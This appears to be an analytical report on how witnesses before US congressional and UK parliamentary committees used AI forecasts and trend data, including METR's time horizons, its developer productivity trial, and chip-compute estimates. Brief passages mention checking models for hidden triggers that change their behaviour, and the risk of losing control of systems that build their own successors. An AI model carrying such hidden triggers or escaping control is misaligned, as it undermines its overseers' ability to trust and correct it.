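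| Mahmood | Chinese AI is about seven months behind | Epoch AI |
| Mahmood | Google owns five times as much AI compute as all of China | Epoch AI |
| Feith | Huawei will make 1–2% as much AI compute as the US in 2026 | Institute for Progress |
| Feith | Nvidia's best chips are 5–8 times as powerful as Huawei's, and perhaps 17 times by 2027 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Feith | Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute | Epoch AI |

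### Chief executives as forecasters

Toner told the subcommittee that the heads of the leading companies expected to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as human experts across many fields, within two to five years. In a note in her written testimony, which CSET published, she quoted three of them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said it was three to five years away.

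According to the official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), Toner added that many top researchers agreed and that the prediction was "not just marketing hype". However, the note quotes only the three executives. Some researchers agreed, but the forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey reached a 50% probability only in 2047, about two decades later than the executives predicted.

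A witness has reasons to quote executives anyway. Members of Congress know the executives' names, executives see new models before anyone outside their companies does, and nobody can dispute that they made the predictions. METR's time-horizon trend, then seven weeks old, would have been harder to explain in five minutes and included no date for AGI.

Toner said that even if two to five years was too optimistic, the possibility of human-level AI in the foreseeable future was reason enough to protect the companies' secrets and monitor what they were building. Her argument depends on evidence that the companies are seriously trying to build human-level AI, and their chief executives are a good source for that.

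AI companies' financial interest makes them a less reliable source on whether they will succeed. Repetition can also easily make one company's view look like several independent forecasts. METR quoted Amodei's prediction to the White House in March 2025, Toner quoted it to the subcommittee in May, and Amodei's colleague Clark gave the China committee almost the same date in June.

No member asked Toner about the figure of two to five years. They asked mostly about trade secrets, export controls and visas for foreign researchers. Another witness, the cybersecurity executive Nicholas Andersen, said that the country had "2-5 years to close the most dangerous gaps" in its defences. He gave no source and was discussing a different subject, but a listener could have taken his remark as support for Toner's figure.

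So far, the executives' forecast looks more accurate than the survey's. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project also expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The executives' financial interest was a good reason to ask for their evidence, but it didn't mean their forecast was wrong.

### Clark's date at the House China committee

The House Select Committee on the CCP called its June 2025 hearing to examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI, according to its *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). The committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records a session of an hour and forty minutes in which Clark described his timeline in at least five ways.

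| Occasion | What Clark said |
|---|---|
| Opening statement | Powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" |
| Darin LaHood's question about pausing state AI laws | "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" |
| Seth Moulton's question on the same subject | Companies will build very powerful systems in "single-digit years" |
| Jill Tokuda's question about paying for infrastructure | Truly powerful systems in "several years", if Anthropic is right |
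| Ro Khanna's question about a deadline for safety tests | "Powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" |

"Arrives" is a flat prediction, while "could be buildable" describes a possibility and "single-digit years" could mean nine. Clark was answering quickly and probably didn't mean to revise his forecast each time, but a legislature would plan very differently for eighteen months than for nine years.

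His definition of powerful AI was just as loose. He described it both as "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities", which one good year of progress might satisfy, and as "a country of geniuses in a data center", which is far more demanding. He gave no probability. Neither his speech nor his written testimony cites METR's trend or any other measurement to support the date.

Members did not ask what Clark's date was based on, though they used it in ways that were reasonable if the forecast was sound. Congress was then considering a moratorium on state AI laws. Clark said that with so little time left, Congress should keep the option of state action unless it passed a federal framework. Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, replied that he hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes at the end of that week. Khanna, a California Democrat, asked when the government needed agreed tests for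 dangerous capabilities. Clark counted back from his forecast and said ideally within a year.

Clark's advice didn't fit his timeline well. When Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks, Clark said it was too early and that the tests had to come first. If powerful AI was eighteen months away and the tests took a year, Congress would have about six months to pass a law and put it into effect.

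The other two witnesses were much less certain. Mahnken said it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how the competition would develop. Beall said nobody knew when AGI might arrive, though he mentioned a "San Francisco consensus" that it could come sooner than anyone was ready for. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks. The only witness who gave a specific date was the one whose company was trying to build AGI. Nobody asked the three to compare their views.

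Several members took very advanced AI seriously. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said AI systems would soon do their own research and development and asked where the "red line" was for China. Beall said the red line was just such a system, one able to build its own successors. Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of an advanced system, but ran out of time and requested written answers. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members.

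Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, came closest to questioning the source of the forecast. She asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, given that some of its senior people had worked at Open Philanthropy or in the Biden administration. She didn't ask about the more direct conflict, that AI companies benefit when people expect AI to become very powerful. Moulton asked a follow-up question about international norms for military AI, which Clark (2025) answered that September in *Questions for the Record*.

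Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* treated the hearing as a sign that lawmakers were starting to understand the technology and its risks. thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* also saw progress but criticised Clark for playing down what Anthropic knew, including in the answer to Khanna about testing. The transcript supports both judgements. It also shows that members voiced concern about AGI throughout the morning without examining the forecast behind that concern.

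### How far behind Chinese models are

Clark had much more evidence for his claim about DeepSeek than for his date. He wrote in his testimony that both versions of DeepSeek's R1, released in January and May 2025, were about six months behind the best US models at the time of their release on some of Anthropic's national security tests.

The results varied widely between tests. In one, models had to write code to make another AI model train faster. The May version of R1 achieved a median speed-up of 8.5%. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was seven months older and achieved about 26%, so R1 was clearly more than six months behind on that test. Claude Opus 4 achieved 200%, and an experienced human engineer achieved 400%. But R1 beat Anthropic's newest models on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons. "About six months" is a fair summary only if the reader knows that it covers both results.

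Anthropic was also testing a competitor's model with tests that outsiders couldn't repeat. Clark argued that such tests have to stay private because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes an outside estimate more valuable.

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had been seven months behind the US frontier on average since 2023, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Mahmood cited this in April for the claim that China's capabilities are "generally considered to be about seven months behind", which presents one group's average over about three years as a general view of the current gap.

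Carson, an Indiana Democrat, began the April hearing by recalling that the previous year's hearing had shown the stakes "could not be higher". Mahmood attributed the lag to theft. He showed the committee Epoch AI's chart of the best US and Chinese models and argued that independent innovation would be "highly unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern". He said Chinese companies' distillation of American models could explain the pattern, but cited no source for this inference.

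A steady gap can arise without any copying. Suppose that capability depends only on training compute and that both countries increase their compute at the same rate. The country with less compute then stays behind by a fixed amount of time. With the largest training runs growing about 4.6-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a compute disadvantage of

4.6^(7/12) ≈ 2.4

A Chinese developer that always trained with 2.4 times less compute than the American leader would stay seven months behind, no matter how original its research was. This is a simplification, because methods also improve and spread through published papers and people changing jobs. But the chart is as consistent with this explanation as with Mahmood's.

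The evidence that distillation happens is much better. Mahmood cited Anthropic's report that attackers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. He conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding up Chinese AI.

Toner had already argued about this in May 2025 with another witness, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who called DeepSeek's progress "straight-up stealing". Toner replied that US developers commonly used distillation too, that it seemed to be a small part of how DeepSeek had built its model, and that the company had also innovated. A year later, six days after Mahmood testified, Toner (2026) told senators that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation but that it was far from the only factor. This reading is more careful and is consistent with Epoch AI's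 chart.

Mahmood made two other claims that go beyond their sources. He wrote that research and experiments use "the vast majority of computing power at many frontier developers", but the Epoch AI article he cited, *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, covers only OpenAI. He also credited researchers with accurately predicting in 2022 how AI's energy demand would grow, but the paper he cited, the Epoch researchers' 2022 study, is about training compute. More compute needs more electricity, but the amount depends on how efficient the chips are.

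If, as his comparison suggests, all Chinese organisations together own only a fifth as much AI compute as Google, it is surprising that their best models are just seven months behind. Distillation and good engineering may partly explain this, and so may rented compute, which the comparison leaves out. As Feith told the Senate two months later, Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and even Virginia.

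### Testing a borrowed chip comparison

Feith called compute the likely "decisive factor" in the competition. His most striking evidence was that Huawei's 2026 output of advanced AI chips, measured by computing power, would be only about 1–2% of the American total. He took this from the Institute for Progress, which had forecast 62,000 to 160,000 units for Huawei and 6.89 million for the US. The unit is one Nvidia B300 chip, and the forecast converts other chips into the number of B300s that would do the same work. The percentages follow directly:

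62,000 / 6,890,000 ≈ 0.9%

160,000 / 6,890,000 ≈ 2.3%

Feith's rounding was fair, but the comparison is between one Chinese company and the whole United States, so it leaves out any other Chinese chipmakers. The term "U.S. production" is also misleading. Clark testified in writing that 90% of leading-edge chip manufacturing takes place outside the United States, so the 6.89 million must be mostly chips designed by American companies and made abroad.

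The forecast dates from October 2025. When Feith used it in June 2026, nearly half the year it covered had passed, but he didn't say whether production so far had matched it. He gave a range for Huawei but a single figure for the US, though the US forecast of 6.89 million chips must also be uncertain. This uncertainty matters little for his main point, because Huawei's share would still be only about 3% if the US figure were a quarter too high and Huawei reached the top of its range.

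The comparison is strong evidence that Huawei can't soon replace Nvidia, but it is a poor measure of how much compute China has because it covers only one year's output and leaves out chips that Chinese companies already own, rent or smuggle. The figures also can't show how much of Huawei's weakness is due to export controls, although Feith noted that Chinese AI companies complain of chip shortages. At Toner's hearing, Jensen had called the controls "utterly" futile, while Toner saw signs of "a huge success".

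Feith's smuggling estimate fills part of the gap. Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, an older and slower chip than the B300, had been smuggled through 2025. The median estimate was about 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute. That implies a total of about 2 million H100s, of which about 1.3 million were not smuggled. If the 1.3 million is right, the smuggled share could be anywhere from 18% to 55%. Feith gave the range for the number of chips but not for the share, which is the figure people are likely to repeat.

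Feith's two estimates use different units but can be roughly compared. If a B300 does the work of fewer than about four H100s, the median estimate for smuggled chips exceeds Huawei's total expected production for 2026. This comparison supports Feith's case for enforcement better than the 1–2% figure does.

Feith's 660,000 is not directly comparable with the 100,000 that Beall had given the China committee a year earlier, because Beall was counting actual chips smuggled in 2024 alone. Beall said "an estimated 100,000" in his opening statement and later "over 100,000" in reply to the chair, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican.

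Moolenaar had asked about the Chip Security Act, a bill he had introduced to require companies to build location checks into advanced chips. Feith urged senators to pass the same bill, along with five others on exports, cloud access and distillation. Smuggling estimates thus had a clearer legislative use than any AGI forecast, although they can show only that many chips are smuggled, not how many the bill would stop.

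### The chairs' report on Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were choosing these models because they were good, cheap and easy to customise. They called this a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

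The seven-month lag reported by Epoch AI supports the claim that the Chinese models are good. A company that handles customer messages may lose little by using a model that matches the best American model of seven months ago, especially if it costs much less. The lag does not measure whether the models are safe to use. Clark's evidence from 2025 is more relevant to safety. The updated R1 refused only 4 of 24 dangerous questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. Clark also told the China committee that checking a single model for hidden triggers that change its behaviour would take an Anthropic team about a month. But the refusal figures come from one competitor's tests of one developer's model, well over a year before the report.

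The chairs also recommended building up American open models. Beall had warned the China committee that Chinese developers could download such models and run them on the chips they already had, which would undercut the export controls. Trend data could help policymakers weigh this risk if they showed how much Chinese developers gain from each American release, but an average lag between the two countries doesn't measure that.

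## Congressional hearings on jobs and the economy, 2025 and 2026

At four congressional hearings on jobs and the economy between September 2025 and July 2026, two witnesses used METR's research to support very different claims. Samuel Hammond told a House subcommittee that AI agents might soon complete tasks that take people a full working day. Nine months later, Will Rinehart told the Senate Banking Committee that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower. Each witness cited a real METR result but did not mention the other.

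Hammond is chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025) is the official transcript of the September hearing. The other witnesses were Kinsey Fabrizio, who runs a trade association for technology companies, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, invited by the Democrats. Turner Lee (2025) also filed longer written testimony. In March 2026, Muro (2026), also from Brookings, gave a statement to a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Rinehart's *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026) reviewed studies of AI at work for the June hearing where David Feith presented chip estimates. Palagashvili's *AI and the American Workforce* (2026) covered similar topics for a Senate labour subcommittee in July.

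| Witness | Trend or forecasting data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond | METR's time horizon, Jack Clark's forecast, a 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 | The government should monitor the leading models and restrict chip exports |
| Turner Lee | A survey of AI researchers, chief executives' dates for AGI | AGI is doubtful, so Congress should deal with present harms |
| Muro | A count of AI models by country, a forecast of Chinese spending | Congress should pay for more research |
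| Rinehart | METR's trial of programmers | AI has limits, especially for highly skilled workers |
| Palagashvili | None | AI has not caused broad job losses so far, and the statistics need improving |

### Hammond's eight-hour forecast

Hammond told the subcommittee that the length of tasks AI agents can perform "doubles roughly every four to seven months", and that this trend had held for six years. He said GPT-5 could do tasks that take engineers 2 hours 17 minutes on average. If the trend continued, agents were two doublings, or 8 to 14 months, away from tasks that take a full eight-hour day. The arithmetic is sound, and he rounded it cautiously:

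log₂(480 minutes / 137 minutes) ≈ 1.8 doublings

1.8 × 4 months ≈ 7 months; 1.8 × 7 months ≈ 13 months

Hammond also gave a range of rates, which METR had left out of its forecast for the White House six months earlier. Only the slower rate, the seven-month doubling time reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had held for six years. He had good reason to include the faster rate, because METR (2025) had noted that summer that recent progress might be outpacing the long-term trend.

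Hammond left out the 50% success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that models need about two more doublings to do at 80% success what they now do at 50%. Adding those to Hammond's two doublings gives 16 to 28 months, which is between January 2027 and January 2028. He also dropped the restriction to software when he moved from what engineers do in two hours to what "humans" do in a day. PYMNTS's *US House Panel Examines AI’s Rapid Advances, Risks and Impacts* repeated his figures without the success rate.

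An eight-hour horizon also doesn't necessarily mean that an AI system can replace an employee for a day, because most people's working days don't consist of one self-contained eight-hour task. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to the working day, week, month and year, but calls the resulting dates extrapolations, "not a forecast of product replacement".

By METR's measure, AI progressed slightly faster than Hammond had forecast. Less than six months after the hearing, one model had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, though the estimate was very uncertain. At the hearing, no member asked Hammond about the METR figures or what they implied for employment.

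### How a date changed during the hearing

The chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, asked Hammond about the "singularity", which Elon Musk had said could come as early as 2026. Hammond described it as the point when AI systems can build their own successors. He called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" but thought AI would cross a threshold of that kind this decade. He leaned towards 2029, the year the futurist Ray Kurzweil had given in 1999 for AI reaching human level. Hammond said current trend lines suggested that Kurzweil was right, but he didn't say which ones. METR's trend alone can't establish that AI will reach human level in 2029, because no particular time horizon marks that level.

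A few minutes later John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, said Hammond had predicted the singularity for 2026 and asked the other witnesses for their dates. Hammond did not correct him. Turner Lee said it would take longer and Fabrizio agreed, but neither gave a year. The transcript contains both Hammond's actual answer and McGuire's version, which is three years earlier, so anyone searching it for a forecast could quote the wrong one.

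Hammond also repeated Clark's June forecast for transformative AI. He thought it "plausible" that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would appear by the end of 2025, but again gave no measurement to support the date.

Turner Lee used forecasting evidence to argue the other way. Her written testimony contrasted three chief executives' predictions of AGI within a few years with a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. More than three-quarters of respondents did not think current methods were likely to lead to AGI. But the survey question wasn't about timing, and a researcher could doubt current methods while expecting better ones soon. At the hearing, she said she was sceptical about AGI "simply because we just do not know enough". That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but it doesn't support a late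 date any more than an early one.

### What members asked about jobs

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked what Congress could do for people who lose their jobs to AI. He described companies replacing a 40-person IT department with AI and about five staff, and a job fair in his district full of IT graduates who couldn't find work.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, said chief executives were warning that AI would take 30% of the workforce by 2045. He later cited an unnamed "AI titan" who had said that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would be gone within one to five years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had made nearly the same prediction in May 2025, but he had said that AI *could* eliminate those jobs. Crane's two figures imply very different rates of change, and no one asked where either came from. Fabrizio replied that the jobs would change rather than disappear, but gave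 no figures.

Hammond had just described how soon AI might do day-long tasks, yet he was "relatively optimistic" about jobs in the short run. He argued that white-collar workers adapt well and that building data centres creates work for electricians. Once AI could do software engineering, he said, "we all become software engineers". These views can be consistent with his forecast, because employers may hire more people when AI makes each worker more productive. Nobody asked him how far this would hold if AI could do a whole day's work.

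Near the end of the hearing, Turner Lee said people needed more research and data before asserting what the workforce would look like. METR had published about two months earlier, but no witness mentioned it.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their own project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

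The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. For each one, they first estimated how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured

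S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks. The developers had expected S to be −24%, but it was +19%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, not the 76 they had expected. Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

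The trial had only 16 developers, so its estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. But each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill can't easily explain the result. The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that many of the causes were specific to this setting. They did not think the trial showed that AI was useless for other work, or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers.

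Users in this trial wrongly believed that AI had helped them. That finding may matter more to Congress than the slowdown, because members mostly hear about AI's benefits from executives and users.

### The February 2026 update

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published the results on 24 February.

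| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't prove that AI saved time. METR believes the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so they struggled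 to say how long each task had taken.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up these developers by early 2026, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is less careful. It says the new data suggest "material acceleration" and omits the intervals, though it warns that the method had become unreliable.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and found time savings of 5% to 25% depending on the developers and tasks, compared with about 6% overall. The author deliberately chose some values that favoured large savings, to explore what the missing tasks might have hidden. After February 2026, people could still cite the trial as evidence about early-2025 tools, but not about current ones.

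### Why the slowdown and the rising time horizon can both be true

The time horizon is based on self-contained tasks, and the human times are closer to a new hire's. In the trial, METR timed developers using AI on projects they knew well, and other developers usually reviewed the finished code. AI therefore had to save time for much faster workers, and its code had to meet a higher standard.

The tools were also weak by METR's own measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56-minute horizon was about half the length of the average task in the trial. As Fithian points out, the chance of success at each task length is more informative than the horizon alone. If Claude's success rate fell with task length the way GPT-5's does, it would complete about 35% of two-hour benchmark tasks.

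A simple model shows how such a tool can cost time:

time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

Here T is how long the task takes without AI, p is the chance that the AI's work is good enough to use, and c is the time the developer spends on instructions, waiting and checking. AI saves time only if c is less than p × T. For a two-hour task with a 35% chance of success, c must be less than 42 minutes.

The chance that the AI's work is usable, p, is lower in a real project. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would not accept many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. If the AI's work were usable one time in ten, the limit would fall to 12 minutes. A developer who spent 35 minutes on the AI's work would then need 143 minutes in total, 19% longer than working alone.

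On the same curve, an AI model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 81% of two-hour tasks. Spending the same 35 minutes would then cut the expected time from 120 minutes to about 58. The saving would be smaller on real projects, but by this calculation a steadily rising horizon can turn a slowdown into a speed-up within a year or so.

It leaves out some important things, such as partly useful answers. It also assumes that developers always try the AI, but those in the trial could ignore it. They lost time partly because they misjudged when the AI would help, and a better model doesn't automatically correct that.

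### Rinehart's use of the trial

Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, cited the trial in June 2026, more than three months after METR's update. He gave the sample of 16 developers and 246 tasks, called the study "much more limited" than others, and correctly reported both the 19% slowdown and the developers' belief that they had saved 20%. (He swapped the two groups of experts, which makes a difference of one percentage point.)

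He left out the confidence interval and the update. Only the study's title, in a footnote, showed that the tools dated from early 2025. He concluded that AI had "real limits", especially for the most skilled workers. The trial can't support the point about skill, because all 16 developers were experienced and METR had no novices to compare them with. A study of 5,179 customer support agents, which Rinehart also cited, is better evidence. Novices and lower-skilled agents became about 34% more productive with AI, while experienced agents gained little.

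The trial was one exception in a mostly favourable review. Rinehart also described three field experiments in which programmers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. But he found much weaker effects on whole companies and the labour market. In Denmark, surveys of 25,000 workers showed average time savings of 2.8% and no measurable change in pay or employment.

Those surveys date from late 2023 and 2024. Rinehart also described an experiment on business tasks as "recent work" from 2026, when a journal published it, but its authors first released the results in 2023. Careful workplace research inevitably involves some delay, but models have improved so much since 2023 that witnesses need to say which tools each study tested.

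Rinehart never mentioned the time horizon, and his appendix on the economics of computing power contains no Epoch AI data. He advised Congress to prepare for several possible futures and to track "leading indicators". He recommended better data on how ideas and workers move between universities and companies, rather than the time horizon or repeated trials like METR's, which are obvious candidates.

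Hammond had cited the trend but not the trial, so a legislator who heard only Hammond could have expected AI to take over whole working days within about a year. Rinehart cited the trial but left out the trend and the update, so a legislator who read only Rinehart could have thought that AI still slowed down the best programmers.

### Muro and Palagashvili

Muro told senators that the US had developed 40 AI models in 2024 and China 15. These figures appear to come from Stanford University's *AI Index*, which took them from Epoch AI's list of notable models. Because he left out the word "notable", his statement suggests that the US produced only 40 models in total. He used no METR data and no forecast of AI capabilities.

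Muro then cited a market research company's forecast that Chinese spending on generative AI would grow by 86% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 22-fold overall. He used both figures to argue for more federal research funding. More than half of the forecast period had already passed, but he didn't compare the forecast with actual spending.

On jobs, Muro cited a Brookings estimate that 30% of workers could see at least half of their tasks disrupted by generative AI "in the coming years". The estimate measures exposure, meaning how much of a job AI might affect. It does not give a date or separate workers who would benefit from those who would lose out, though Muro said there would be both. He used it to argue for retraining and temporary income support.

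Palagashvili, a labour economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, relied on surveys and employment records and used no capability data or forecasts. More than 95% of companies using AI reported no change in their total employment. The clearest warning sign was weaker hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. But job postings in the most exposed occupations had peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so she thought AI's role remained uncertain.

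Her conclusion that there had been no broad job loss so far doesn't contradict Hammond's forecast, because she was describing what had happened to employment and he was extrapolating what AI could do. She also said that displacement could still come. Her finding is the better evidence for deciding whether workers need help today, but it is little help in predicting a sudden change.

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%, depending on the source and definition. When the Census Bureau asked about AI in "any business function" instead of only in producing goods or services, the reported share rose from 10% to 17%. Palagashvili also found that applications to start businesses unlikely to hire anyone rose 26.8% in two years in sectors exposed to AI but barely changed in a comparison group. Some people who disappear from payroll data may therefore be working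 for themselves, though she stressed that this didn't prove AI caused the increase.

Palagashvili supported the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill that would add questions about AI to several federal surveys, including the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which METR had also wanted to extend. She wanted to link companies' answers to data on their hiring and pay. She didn't cite METR, and labour economists had their own reasons to want the data.

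## UK inquiries into human rights and the workforce, 2025 and 2026

While Congress held its hearings on China and jobs, two UK parliamentary committees were running longer inquiries into AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, with six members from each House, began studying how to regulate AI in July 2025. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee began examining AI, business and the workforce in early 2026. Members of both committees asked witnesses for predictions, but no trend researcher sat on the panels that looked furthest ahead. The forecasts came mostly from professors and ministers.

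### What the committees asked for in writing

In its call for evidence, the human rights committee assumed that AI is developing quickly. Gillie reports in *Parliamentary Inquiry Launched on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* that the committee asked how AI affects rights, whether existing law is adequate and what new law might be needed. Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, quote the question closest to forecasting: "How might regulation match the pace of AI technology development". The committee gave AI agents as an example.

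The question did not require respondents to state the pace, and Kiden and colleagues gave no growth rate or date. They advised regulators to get involved while developers are still designing a system, and mentioned forecasting and scenario planning as useful methods. The Lords committee of 2023 had asked more directly how models would develop over three years.

According to the Homecare Association's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the Business and Trade Committee asked which sectors were adopting AI, which workers it would affect and how, and what infrastructure, skills and regulation the country needed. The committee did not ask about future AI capabilities, so anyone predicting the effect on workers had to make their own assumptions about them.

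BCS, the professional body for IT, used a January 2025 survey in its written evidence, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). It reported that AI deployment was concentrated in information technology (17%), customer services (14%) and health and social care (14%). It later described the same survey's figures for law and retail as "perceived impact", so the 17% is probably the share of respondents who named information technology, not the share of IT firms using AI. BCS also reported that 61% of senior technology leaders called AI their organisation's deepest skills gap, up from 59% a year earlier. It didn't say how many leaders were surveyed, and each survey would have needed about 4,600 to distinguish a two-point rise from chance.

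### A ten-year forecast with a degree of certainty

The Joint Committee on Human Rights advertised its session of 17 December 2025 as *Regulating the unknown*. After a first panel of legal experts, members heard from Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in work and education at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI. The committee published the transcript of this second panel as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025).

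Lord Murray of Blidworth asked the witnesses what impacts they expected over the next ten years, and "what degree of certainty you would attach to your forecast". This was a better question than most in Congress, because he asked for a probability along with the prediction.

Yampolskiy relied on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. He said they pointed to human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, depending on the definition. He defined this as AI that can do any useful work expected of an online employee. He said superintelligence would very likely follow soon after, and that automation would cause unprecedented unemployment. He thought "probably a 90% chance of that happening within that timeframe" was reasonable.

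It isn't clear whether "that" meant only human-level AI or also the unemployment. Yampolskiy named no market, and the 90% doesn't follow from the dates he gave. If traders' median date for human-level AI is 2030, they give it a 50% chance of arriving by then. So the 90% looks like his own judgement, added to a date from the markets. A follow-up question could have settled this, but Lord Murray instead asked, "How do you stop it being developed?"

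Yampolskiy volunteered the caveat that having a capability is different from using it across the economy. He said engineers invented video calls in the 1970s, but people didn't adopt them until the iPhone. If the same happens with AI, human-level systems could arrive when he predicts, but mass unemployment could come much later.

Mollick used forecasting data to argue that forecasts were unreliable. He cited a tournament that Philip Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

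One such miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were bad, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But both groups underestimated the pace of progress, even the insiders, who gave the result more than three times the probability that the other group did. No one asked Yampolskiy about this, though it complicates his argument. It is a reason to trust pooled forecasts less, including prediction markets, but it also suggests that AI may arrive sooner than they imply.

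Mollick described three scenarios when asked for his forecast. He thought progress was unlikely to stop. He thought AI was more likely to stay "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks but too weak at others to replace people completely. He had no way to measure the chance of the third, destructive superintelligence. He was confident only that companies would keep changing how people work as they adopted AI, even if the models never improved again.

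The chair, Lord Alton of Liverpool, rightly called this "a very honest and candid reply". The prediction about adoption is hard to fault because it doesn't depend on further technical progress. But Lord Murray had asked for a degree of certainty, and a government with a limited budget needs at least rough odds to decide which scenario to prepare for first.

### Eleven out of ten

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had just received a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He asked the witnesses how concerned they were "on a scale of one to 10". Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick said four or five, then settled on five.

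A level of concern combines how likely something is with how bad it would be, so two people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 50% could both reasonably answer ten. Mollick was sceptical about superintelligence but still answered five, partly because the possible outcome was the destruction of the world. An answer of eleven can't be checked later, unlike Yampolskiy's 90% forecast, which can be compared with what has happened by the end of 2030.

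His range for human-level AI doesn't look extreme a year later, since the AI Futures Project now gives roughly even odds of something similar before 2028.

The panel's only measurement of recent progress came in reply to the last question, in which Lord Dholakia asked for two recommendations. Mollick wanted a fast-moving policy body that stayed close to the latest models. To show why, he described GDPval, an OpenAI test. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote typical tasks from their own fields. Other experts did the tasks, which took them four to eight hours or more. A third group then compared the human and AI work without knowing which was which.

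Mollick said that graders had preferred the best model's work about 48% of the time when the test came out, and that the figure was about 73% for an OpenAI model released the week before the session. He warned that the second number might be slightly off. OpenAI's headline scores count ties as well as wins, so "preferred" is too strong.

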